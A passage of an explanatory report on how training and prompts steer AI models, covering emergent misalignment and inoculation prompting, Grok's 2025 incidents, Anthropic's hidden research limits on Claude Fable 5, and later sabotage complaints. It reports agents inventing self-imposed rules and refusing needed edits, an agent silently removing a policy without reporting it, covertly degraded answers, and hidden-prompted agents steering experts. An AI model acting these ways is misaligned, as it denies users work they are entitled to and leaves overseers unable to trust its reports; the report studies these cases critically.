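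The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, the way a programmer stores text in code. Misaligned answers rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was still 22.3%. The model had mostly learned from the good data when to behave well. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, and the cue need not involve code. They trained another GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

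Training on good examples afterward worked much better than mixing them in. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python cue, though this was still about ten times its rate without the cue. The seemingly harmless control, which used requested insecure code, also had a hidden effect in GPT-4.1. That model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

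OpenAI found the strongest cue for ChatGPT's mentions of goblins because it was a personality that users selected from a menu. Other cues can be harder to find, and someone who does not know which bad examples are in the training data is unlikely to guess that a model gives hostile answers when a prompt mentions fish.

### Inoculation prompting

The control with requested insecure code suggests a remedy, which is to ask for the unwanted behavior during training. Two groups developed this idea independently and published it in October 2025, both calling it inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A developer who wants a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish adds the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, trains as usual, and then removes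 the prompt. The resulting model answers in English and still often uses capitals.

Their explanation is that training changes a model less when the examples are less surprising. With the instruction in place, the model is already likely to respond in Spanish, so training does little to make it use Spanish more in general. Nothing in the prompt makes capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn to use them.

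The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training datasets, one of them the insecure code. In all three cases, the models gave misaligned answers much less often when tested without that sentence, and they kept the narrow behavior they had been trained on. In the other study, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on programs that cheated by passing just the one test shown in the request. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training.

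Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, and the company has begun using the method to train Claude, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

How well an inoculation prompt works depends heavily on its content. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best brought out a behavior before training usually protected best against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo prompt that described a coding assistant without mentioning flawed code, and it did not help. This may partly explain why the Nerdy prompt failed to confine the goblin mentions to that personality. Like an inoculation prompt, it was present whenever the model earned the reward, but it told the model to be playful and never mentioned creatures. This is only a guess, because both October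 studies used supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning.

A developer also has to know what to inoculate against, and OpenAI needed months to connect the goblins with a reward. Small changes in wording can weaken the effect. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that the protection weakens with longer training. Two of their six models also became more willing to misbehave on request. The method can also interfere with traits the developer wants. For example, the Spanish prompt made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well.

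The more worrying limit is that inoculation can itself produce conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the format of those 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time when the prompt was absent, but the successfully inoculated models gave it almost every time when the prompt was present. They also gave it at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked better, and only prompts very close to it made the models adopt the persona again.

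Anthropic's models may be less exposed to this, because they learn from their own answers and reason in writing before they reply. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions in supervised fine-tuning on deliberately wrong trivia answers. With the inoculation prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training examples cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Neither change eliminated the problem, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

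Researchers also dispute how much of the benefit is real. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites an argument that any fixed training prompt ties whatever the model learns to that prompt. Removing the prompt would then weaken every trait, wanted or not, so a test without it would overstate the method's benefit. This probably explains part of the apparent benefit but cannot explain all of it, because Wichers and colleagues also trained with irrelevant instructions, such as one against writing C#, and these protected far less well than instructions to cheat.

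Newer variants of inoculation reduce the number of accidental triggers. The adapters in *Inoculation Adapters* left substantially fewer than ordinary inoculation did. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested stratified inoculation prompting and found that the unwanted trait leaked less in all 36 comparisons, with a statistically clear difference in 33. Some triggers remain, however. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers built the inoculation around an invented word, and every prompt they tried that contained it raised misalignment. Negating the prompt or swapping in an English synonym often had the same effect. Developers who inoculate a model know which prompt they used, so they can include it, its opposite and some near variants in their safety tests.

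## System prompt changes that misfired: Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, misbehaved twice in 2025 in its public replies to people on Musk's social network X. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and television, and in July it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI traced the cause to Grok's instructions within days each time, whereas OpenAI needed months to connect its models' mentions of goblins with a reward. By xAI's account, only a few lines of text had changed before each incident.

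### "White genocide" in answers about baseball

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. One of the strange replies that followed went to a baseball podcast that had asked for a shortstop's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). When another user asked how often HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then launched into a rant about white genocide, SpaceDaily reported.

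When a user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Language models readily produce plausible explanations of their own behavior, so this reply alone would be poor evidence, but xAI confirmed most of it. The company announced late on May 15 that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against xAI's policies and values. The announcement did not quote the instruction.

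The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported, while xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. It promised extra checks to prevent employees from doing this again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

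xAI had given much the same explanation in February, when it also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for biased political statements, as The Decoder (2025) points out. "Unauthorized" may well be accurate, but it explains little the second time. If one employee can change what a chatbot tells every user in the middle of the night, the company has a problem with its controls, whatever that employee wanted.

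### The July instructions

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI updated Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The antisemitic posts followed, and xAI blamed them on other instructions.

According to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 changed code that ran before Grok wrote its replies. The update unexpectedly added old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. They were live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI then paused Grok's public replies, though people could still use the chatbot privately.

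xAI tested the instructions and named three as the main culprits, in a thread that Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect "the tone, context and language of the post". The last one began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances in order to be engaging. They also made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought into the thread, including hate speech. The company singled out the instruction about tone, which made Grok follow earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

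Suppose someone posts a joke about their cat and tags Grok. A reply that matches the tone is friendly and a bit silly, which is presumably what the instruction was meant to produce. If the thread consists of slurs, matching its tone means adding more. The line about engagement discourages a stiff refusal, and the line about offending people removes another reason to hold back. Each of the three instructions could pass a quick review, because a reviewer will probably imagine an ordinary post.

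On July 9, Musk attributed the behavior to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". This is compatible with xAI's account, since users who write in a thread have a lot of influence over a bot instructed to mirror it.

xAI apologized for the "horrific behavior", removed the old code and promised to publish the new prompt. By then Grok's insults had led Turkey to block some of its content, and its comments about Polish politicians had brought a complaint to the European Commission, according to Maginative.

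### What outsiders could check

In May, people outside xAI could read many of Grok's replies, but until xAI made its statement, the only explanation they had was Grok's own. After May, they could also read the prompts that xAI chose to publish, so PolitiFact could quote the "politically incorrect" line within days.

Publication helped much less with the July failure. xAI's description implies that Grok received more than the published text on July 8, because xAI's code had added old instructions. A public file shows only what a company intends to send to its model, so an outsider checking what the model received would need the complete input for a particular reply, which xAI did not offer.

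Outsiders could not repeat xAI's test either. The company said it had run "multiple ablations", which here means deleting parts of the prompt and seeing whether the bad replies stop. That is the right kind of experiment, and better evidence than OpenAI gave for the cause of GPT-4o's flattery. But xAI gave no figures, such as how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. It is also unknown whether the published line about political incorrectness made things worse.

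xAI stressed that the faulty code was separate from the underlying language model, as LatestLY reported. This is true of the code but could mislead people about the cause. An instruction to match the tone of a thread can produce praise of Hitler only if the model is willing to write it. Czopek thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a role. Running the same three lines on several companies' models, with the same threads, would show how much the model matters.

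### Why a few lines have such wide effects

A system prompt is part of the input for every reply the bot writes. The model has no separate mechanism for filtering out irrelevant instructions, so a line meant for political arguments is also present when someone asks about a salary. As in OpenAI's A/B test, rare failures are easy to miss. If one thread in a thousand contains hate speech, a developer who tests new wording on 100 random threads has about a 90% chance of seeing no hate speech (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905).

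Developers also train a chatbot both to follow instructions and to refuse to write certain things. These aims usually don't conflict, but they do when the system prompt tells the chatbot to match the tone of a hateful thread. The prompt does not erase the trained refusals, but it makes words that fit the instruction more likely, and sometimes the chatbot then writes something it was trained to refuse. Whether this happens can depend on small differences in wording, so developers cannot predict it just by reading the prompt.

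More precise wording leaves less room for this. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent analyzed data on an exposure and a disease. It reports that the conclusions of one model, GLM-5.2, differed by 88 percentage points between a framing that fitted prior expectations and one that opposed them. When the researchers told the agent exactly which effect to estimate, the gap fell to 72 points. When they also told it which measurements came after the exposure, the gap fell to 54 points, which is still large for instructions that left little to interpret.

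Some prompts have little effect. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested two coding agents on a question about immigration that many human researchers had already analyzed. The researchers' estimates had varied with their own attitudes. When the prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates barely moved, from -0.008 to -0.007 standard deviations. Grok's prompt told it directly how to write, whereas the agents were given an opinion without being told to act on it, which may explain part of the difference.

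Prompts still have advantages. xAI could remove the faulty instructions without retraining Grok, and in May the strange replies ended within hours. Anyone who reads English can review a prompt, but reading a model's weights won't reveal a tendency to mention goblins. Testing an instruction's effect by deleting it and running the same posts again also takes far less compute than training a second model. But because prompts are so quick to change, someone was able to alter Grok's at 3 a.m. without review, and removing an instruction does not delete what Grok has already posted publicly.

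An earlier failure at Google had a similar pattern, though the method may have been different. In February 2024 the company paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to draw people, three weeks after launching the feature. MobileSyrup reported that Gemini had drawn racially diverse groups when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers and the Founding Fathers of the United States. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained for Google that staff had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want that. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning involved training, added instructions or both.

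### Asking for one change and getting two

Failures at companies show that instructions can have side effects, but not how common those side effects are. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured them in a much lower-stakes task, rewriting a text. It scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas instead of a judge model. A computer can then check whether a rewrite meets a request such as "make this slightly more formal".

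Their steering error is the distance between the target and the text that the model actually wrote. They split it into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Side effects are the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the change that the model made:

miscalibration = error along the request / change requested

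side effects = error across the request / change made

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and a teacher wants the difficulty raised to 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text at 0.6 and 0.8, which is close to the requested difficulty but much more formal. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Formality rose by 0.4, and the text moved 0.5 in total (the square root of 0.3² + 0.4²), so the side effects score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

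The main test combined 64 source texts, including news stories, Reddit posts and passages from novels, with 32 goals each. Most goals asked for changes to three of the four properties. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest downloadable Llama model in the test, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Its median side effects score of 0.718 was the best of any model, but still meant that most of the movement was in directions nobody had requested. Larger models judged the size of a change better but were hardly better at leaving other properties alone.

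Some properties tended to change together. For example, when Llama-3.3-70B was asked to make text harder to read, it also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when a request matched this tendency and 0.535 when it went against it, as in "harder to read but less formal". Many users would not mind a little extra formality, so the score probably overstates the practical harm. But users with unusual requests get worse results and may not know why.

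Prompts that added a warning such as "don't change anything else" reduced side effects a little, but the scores stayed high. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, replacing that sentence with more detailed instructions cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, so the warning may have also limited the intended change. Generating several answers and keeping the best one worked better, but doubling the number of answers lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

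Chang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on a simpler version of the task, with only difficulty and formality. The average results depended on what they rewarded:

| Training reward | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Right amount of change only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| No side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
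| Both together | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The original model had low side effects partly because it copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, and an unchanged text has no side effects. Rewarding both parts together ended the copying and produced by far the most accurate rewrites, but it did not reduce side effects on average.

These results come from single user requests, not standing instructions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. They still make the Grok incidents less surprising. If a request to make one paragraph harder to read also makes it more formal, an instruction to be engaging in every conversation can easily change more than its author expects.

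### Experts who followed a hidden instruction

Grok's bad instructions were easy to notice once they took effect because the replies were so strange, but an instruction that produces sensible answers can go unnoticed. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study from October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether such an instruction can steer the person using the model.

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, evaluated an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then recommended either extending the program to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

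The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- compare farms by adjusting for their differences or by tracking changes over time (a method called difference-in-differences)
- cover the full membership or only the enrolled farms
- weight the results by production or count each farm equally

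A coin flip decided which option the agent would favor for each choice and for the final recommendation, and a hidden system prompt gave the agent that preference. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the prompt also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Because the preferences were random, any consistent match between them and the participants' choices must come from the agent.

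On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, which means the agent's lean raised the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points. Many participants probably had no opinion before the agent offered one, since it stated its side first in 77% of decisions. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent then disagreed, 60% switched. No participant suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views.

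The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been chance (p = 0.069). The smaller choices still mattered to the recommendation. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the four leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

Afterward, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Self-reports are therefore a poor measure of how much people rely on an AI.

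The agent did not make participants' work worse. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. Both options were defensible at every step, so no participant made a mistake by following the agent. Someone without a preference loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion.

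The problem appears when many people accept the same suggestion. In a check with no assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Removing the hidden prompt would therefore still push nearly all analysts the same way, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

The study was limited to one task with synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts, and the researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. An effect of 72 points is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but it may be smaller where experts know the subject well or care about the answer. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, was not surprised by the result and suspects that people are easier to influence on tasks that matter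 less to them.

A hidden instruction can also lead people to worse choices. In an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, 233 people asked an AI advisor about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisors had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that preferences for the inferior options rose by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Even so, at least three quarters of participants called these advisors helpful. OpenAI ran into the same problem when it relied on users' ratings of GPT-4o.

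Anthropic's researchers suggested that agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. Turner would put such a rule in the file of standing instructions that programmers keep for their coding agents, so a prompt could counter the problem as well as cause it. Lasser imagines companies, or even governments, writing their values into the prompts of every agent they use, where employees and voters could read them, but she worries that this would make everyone's decisions too similar. Her proposal would also depend on the published prompt being complete, which Grok's apparently was not in July 2025, and on developers disclosing any changes they make to it, which Anthropic at first chose not to do for some users of Claude Fable 5.

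## Hidden limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a hidden limit that weakened its answers when people asked for help building the most advanced language models. Researchers objected so strongly that Anthropic made the limit visible within about two days. In November, customers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine-learning projects, but Anthropic denied it.

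Anthropic weakened Fable 5's answers on purpose, whereas ChatGPT's references to goblins and Grok's praise of Hitler were accidents. The dispute over Fable 5 was therefore mainly about whether a company may steer a model without telling its users.

### What Anthropic planned

Anthropic disclosed the limit in the model's 319-page system card. It applied to requests aimed at developing frontier (the most capable) language models, including work on pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the main passage. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Instead, the safeguards would make its own answers less effective through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient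 fine-tuning".

Prompt modification means changing the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction to keep its advice general. A steering vector, added to the activations, could push the model toward vaguer answers. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a common form called LoRA, the developer adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to one of the model's weight matrices, W:

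W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A company can store this small addition separately and load it only for certain requests, so some users get a slightly altered model while everyone else gets the normal one. Anthropic named these methods only as examples and did not say in that passage how much worse the answers would be.

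Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The share could be much larger within those organizations' own traffic. If 0.1% of organizations sent all the affected requests and were as active as the average customer, they would account for 0.1% of traffic, and Fable 5 would weaken 30% of their answers (0.03/0.1). If they sent ten times as much traffic as the average customer, it would weaken 3%.

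Anthropic used its visible fallback for requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, in which someone trains a new model on Claude's answers. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic expected to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Users who see a fallback notice know that a weaker model wrote the answer, so they can rephrase the question, try another company's model or complain. A user who runs into a hidden limit sees an ordinary answer from Fable 5, and will probably blame its faults on their own instructions or on the idea they are testing.

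### Why limit AI research, and why hide it

Anthropic was concerned that Claude could speed up other developers who build models as risky as its own but with weaker safeguards. It had raised this in a February risk report, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Its June 4 essay, *When AI builds itself*, describes the wider worry. The company's engineers were delivering eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and it thought AI able to design its own successor could arrive before most institutions are ready. Such systems might do much good, but people could also lose control of them.

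Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. But a written rule does little to stop customers who are willing to break it, so the company also wanted a technical limit.

These reasons for limiting the model don't explain why the limit should be hidden. The usual argument for secrecy is that it makes evasion harder. Suppose a rival lab rewords a blocked request, and each new wording has a one-in-five chance of getting past the classifier. After ten tries, the lab has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). If the model shows a notice whenever it blocks a request, the lab can tell which wording worked because no notice appears. If the limit is hidden, the lab has to judge from the answers alone. A company that shows notices may therefore have to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones.

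A well-funded lab can reduce this advantage by running the code it receives, timing it and comparing it with code from another model. A doctoral student who gets one chance to use a shared computing cluster can't easily do that. Hidden limits would therefore tend to mislead the people with the least money to check Claude's work, whereas Anthropic was mainly worried about developers of powerful models.

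### The reaction and the reversal

The day after the launch, Willison wrote that he was not at all keen on a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade a model's work on machine learning without telling the user. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reported that researchers feared only a handful of leading labs would be able to do advanced AI research. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* noted that users also worried they had paid for a model that didn't do what they expected.

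Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote the most detailed criticism in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on Interconnects. He accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, even if the filters were frustrating. But he considered a model misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without notice, and he could no longer trust Fable 5 for his own work. He was not reassured that the restriction affected few people, because he thinks AI's safety depends partly on people outside the few leading labs understanding it. He also asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model.

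Anthropic soon reversed its decision to hide the limits, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune by early afternoon on June 10 in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologized and told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It kept the restriction on frontier model development but promised to tell users when it refused a request or sent it to a weaker model.

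Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and listed the changes at the front. A classifier would now detect requests about frontier model development and trigger a fallback to an Opus model, with the same notices as for biology. Anthropic (2026) kept the concern about speeding up less careful developers and wrote that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

The quick switch suggests that Anthropic could have used a visible fallback from the start. The change may have meant catching more harmless requests, but the revised section gives no new estimate of the share of traffic affected, so the size of any increase is unclear. Lambert praised the speed of the change but said it did not fully repair trust.

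### The case against hidden limits

A hidden limit that affects few requests can still make people doubt many answers. Suppose users give Fable 5 10,000 machine-learning tasks, and the limit applies to ten of them. If the limit makes half of those ten fail, and ordinary mistakes make 10% of the other 9,990 fail, then 5 failures are deliberate and 999 are accidental. Anyone who blames the limit for a given failure would be wrong more than 99% of the time. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell which five failures were deliberate, so every researcher who gets a bad result has some reason to suspect the limit.

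Errors can also spread into later work. A team might ask Claude to write code comparing an old and a new way of training a model. If a hidden limit makes the code for the new method worse, the team may conclude that the method is not worth pursuing and publish that result, which may lead other groups to drop the idea. An open refusal would have delayed the team by a few minutes. According to WIRED, Ball argued that the policy also undermined Anthropic's own position because it limited AI researchers' ability to collaborate on safety.

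The system card lists undermining research at other large AI developers among the ways a misaligned Claude could contribute to serious harm. If engineers at such a company caught Claude writing subtly bad training code, they would urgently want to know whether the model had started doing this by itself. That would be much harder to determine if Anthropic sometimes made Claude's work worse on purpose.

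Lambert also saw the policy as "market entrenchment". This is a reasonable suspicion, because the limits fell on potential competitors while Anthropic used AI to speed up its own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put that speedup at about 1.9 times in November, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). There is also some evidence of a sincere safety motive. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, which presumably puts the company at some disadvantage. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) suggests that Anthropic may have both motives. Either one could lead to the same limits, so the limits don't show which mattered more.

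### Research skills limited in Fable 5.2

Anthropic kept some restrictions on AI research in its later models. Wright reports that, in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic described a visible fallback to the older Opus 5 for a narrow set of tasks in frontier model development and said the safeguards would not covertly alter answers.

Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it also limited this model during training. In a passage that Breunig quotes, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improving the architecture of large language models and optimizing kernels among the affected areas. Kernels are the small programs that carry out calculations on an AI chip, and faster ones let a developer do more training with the same chips.

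Anthropic said Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in these areas. It had judged Opus 5.5 to be as good as or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research, so the new model is probably no worse at this work than the one it replaced. Anthropic seems to have withheld an improvement rather than removed an ability customers already had.

Users can deal with this kind of limit more easily than with the one in June. Anthropic announced it at launch and it applies to every user, so outsiders can measure it, and users who need better kernels can choose another model. Individual answers carry no warning, but there is no hidden system that weakens answers for some requests and not others. Anthropic said it does not alter these abilities while the model is running, apart from visible fallbacks to Opus 5 on a small set of topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips.

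It is less certain that the limits stayed as narrow as Anthropic intended. The company said it had ensured that the training did not affect agentic coding, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research, including interpretability. But training aimed at one behavior often changes others, so this claim needs support from published tests. An X user quoted by Wright found it inconsistent for Anthropic to call alignment unsolved while claiming to constrain a model's abilities without affecting unrelated ones.

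Two results suggest that the model is weak at AI research, though neither shows why. Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, a rival model, on benchmarks of AI development. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that, according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. The training limits might explain both results, but the model may also just give up too easily, a fault that OpenAI had tried to remove from its agents. Anthropic could find out by training a version without the limits and comparing the two on the kinds of research it did not mean to limit.

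### The sabotage complaints of November 2026

On November 24, Pietro Schirano, whose LinkedIn profile lists past contract work as an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when used for machine-learning research. He was so fed up that he built DoNotSabotage, a tool that sent such work to rival models. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) found many Reddit users who reported the same experience and generally considered it anticompetitive.

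A developer known as Astropulse was initially skeptical but tried to check the claim on his own project. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes how he compared a model that Claude had overseen for 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. He also had Gemini audit his other projects, and it reported that Claude had deliberately slowed down his tools.

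Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, wanted filters based on race and IQ. He wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone and had intentionally sabotaged a model for estimating IQ.

Anthropic's spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus told Schirano that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time". In a longer denial posted on November 27, he wrote that Claude sometimes makes mistakes that other agents can find, but that Anthropic has not trained it to sabotage work. He added that some circulating screenshots came from the outdated Fable 5 card. Anthropic had removed those undisclosed safeguards in June, as *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) also reports.

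Arbus attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. For example, an agent might break a test early in a project and make a note never to touch the test files. If the user asks hours later for a change that requires editing those files, the agent might work around them because of that note. Arbus said users can ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and that Anthropic is trying to reduce the problem in future models.

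Anthropic has confirmed some of what the critics allege. It published the policy behind the hidden limits it put in place in June and apologized for it, and it announced that it had limited some research skills in Fable 5.2. No public evidence shows that it has secretly weakened anyone's answers since June. Breunig had seen only screenshots and hearsay, not full traces (complete logs of what an agent read and did) or repeatable experiments.

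Kozloski offered the most specific evidence. In the timestamped record he posted, the agent seems to agree to add a race policy, then removes it without reporting the removal. If the record is accurate, this is a fault, and it resembles the dishonest reporting that helped lead OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But a dating app does not compete with Anthropic's models, and Claude's training on discrimination explains the behavior at least as well as a plan to hold back AI research. Many people would also be reluctant to add such a policy, but they would have reported removing it.

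Astropulse's comparison is weaker evidence. It involves only one model from each assistant, and a training run can go badly because of the data, the settings or bad luck. Step counts alone are a poor basis for comparison, because a step in one run may process many more examples than a step in another. Gemini's audit could identify slow code but could not establish why Claude had written it that way.

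Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's denial either. Arbus said only that "some reports" looked like overcaution, and Anthropic alone can see everything it does to a request. After June, people have good reason to want evidence beyond its denial. But they learned about the June limits from Anthropic's own system card, so the company has at least once disclosed a practice that made it look bad.

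### Initiative that looks like sabotage

Breunig has a more ordinary explanation for many of the complaints. Users get annoyed when an agent keeps stopping to ask questions, so companies build agents that make choices by themselves. An agent bases these choices on its instructions, the code it finds and whatever was common in its training. It also produces more work than anyone could review. Its choices please users who agree with them, but others see incompetence or even sabotage.

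He ran into this himself while doing experiments with Claude. If he made an offhand remark or noted a question for later, Claude would change many variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and run the experiment again. Eventually he largely solved the problem by writing standing instructions that told the model to base its hypotheses on observations and change one variable at a time.

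Breunig had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and says it also affects models with their guardrails removed. An Anthropic policy therefore can't be the general cause, although it could still contribute to some of the complaints about Claude. He adds that the models' developers may rarely notice the problem, because their own habits help determine what a model does by default. A wrong guess can also do more harm in machine-learning research than in web development. A bad choice on a web page is usually visible within minutes, but a training run can take days, and one unreported change can make the result worthless.

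Some users treat Claude's admissions of fault as evidence that it did something wrong. Schirano wrote that Claude will admit "it was a mistake", but Breunig points out that a model will almost always apologize to an angry user, even when it made a good choice. He suggests testing this by pretending to be angry about great work.

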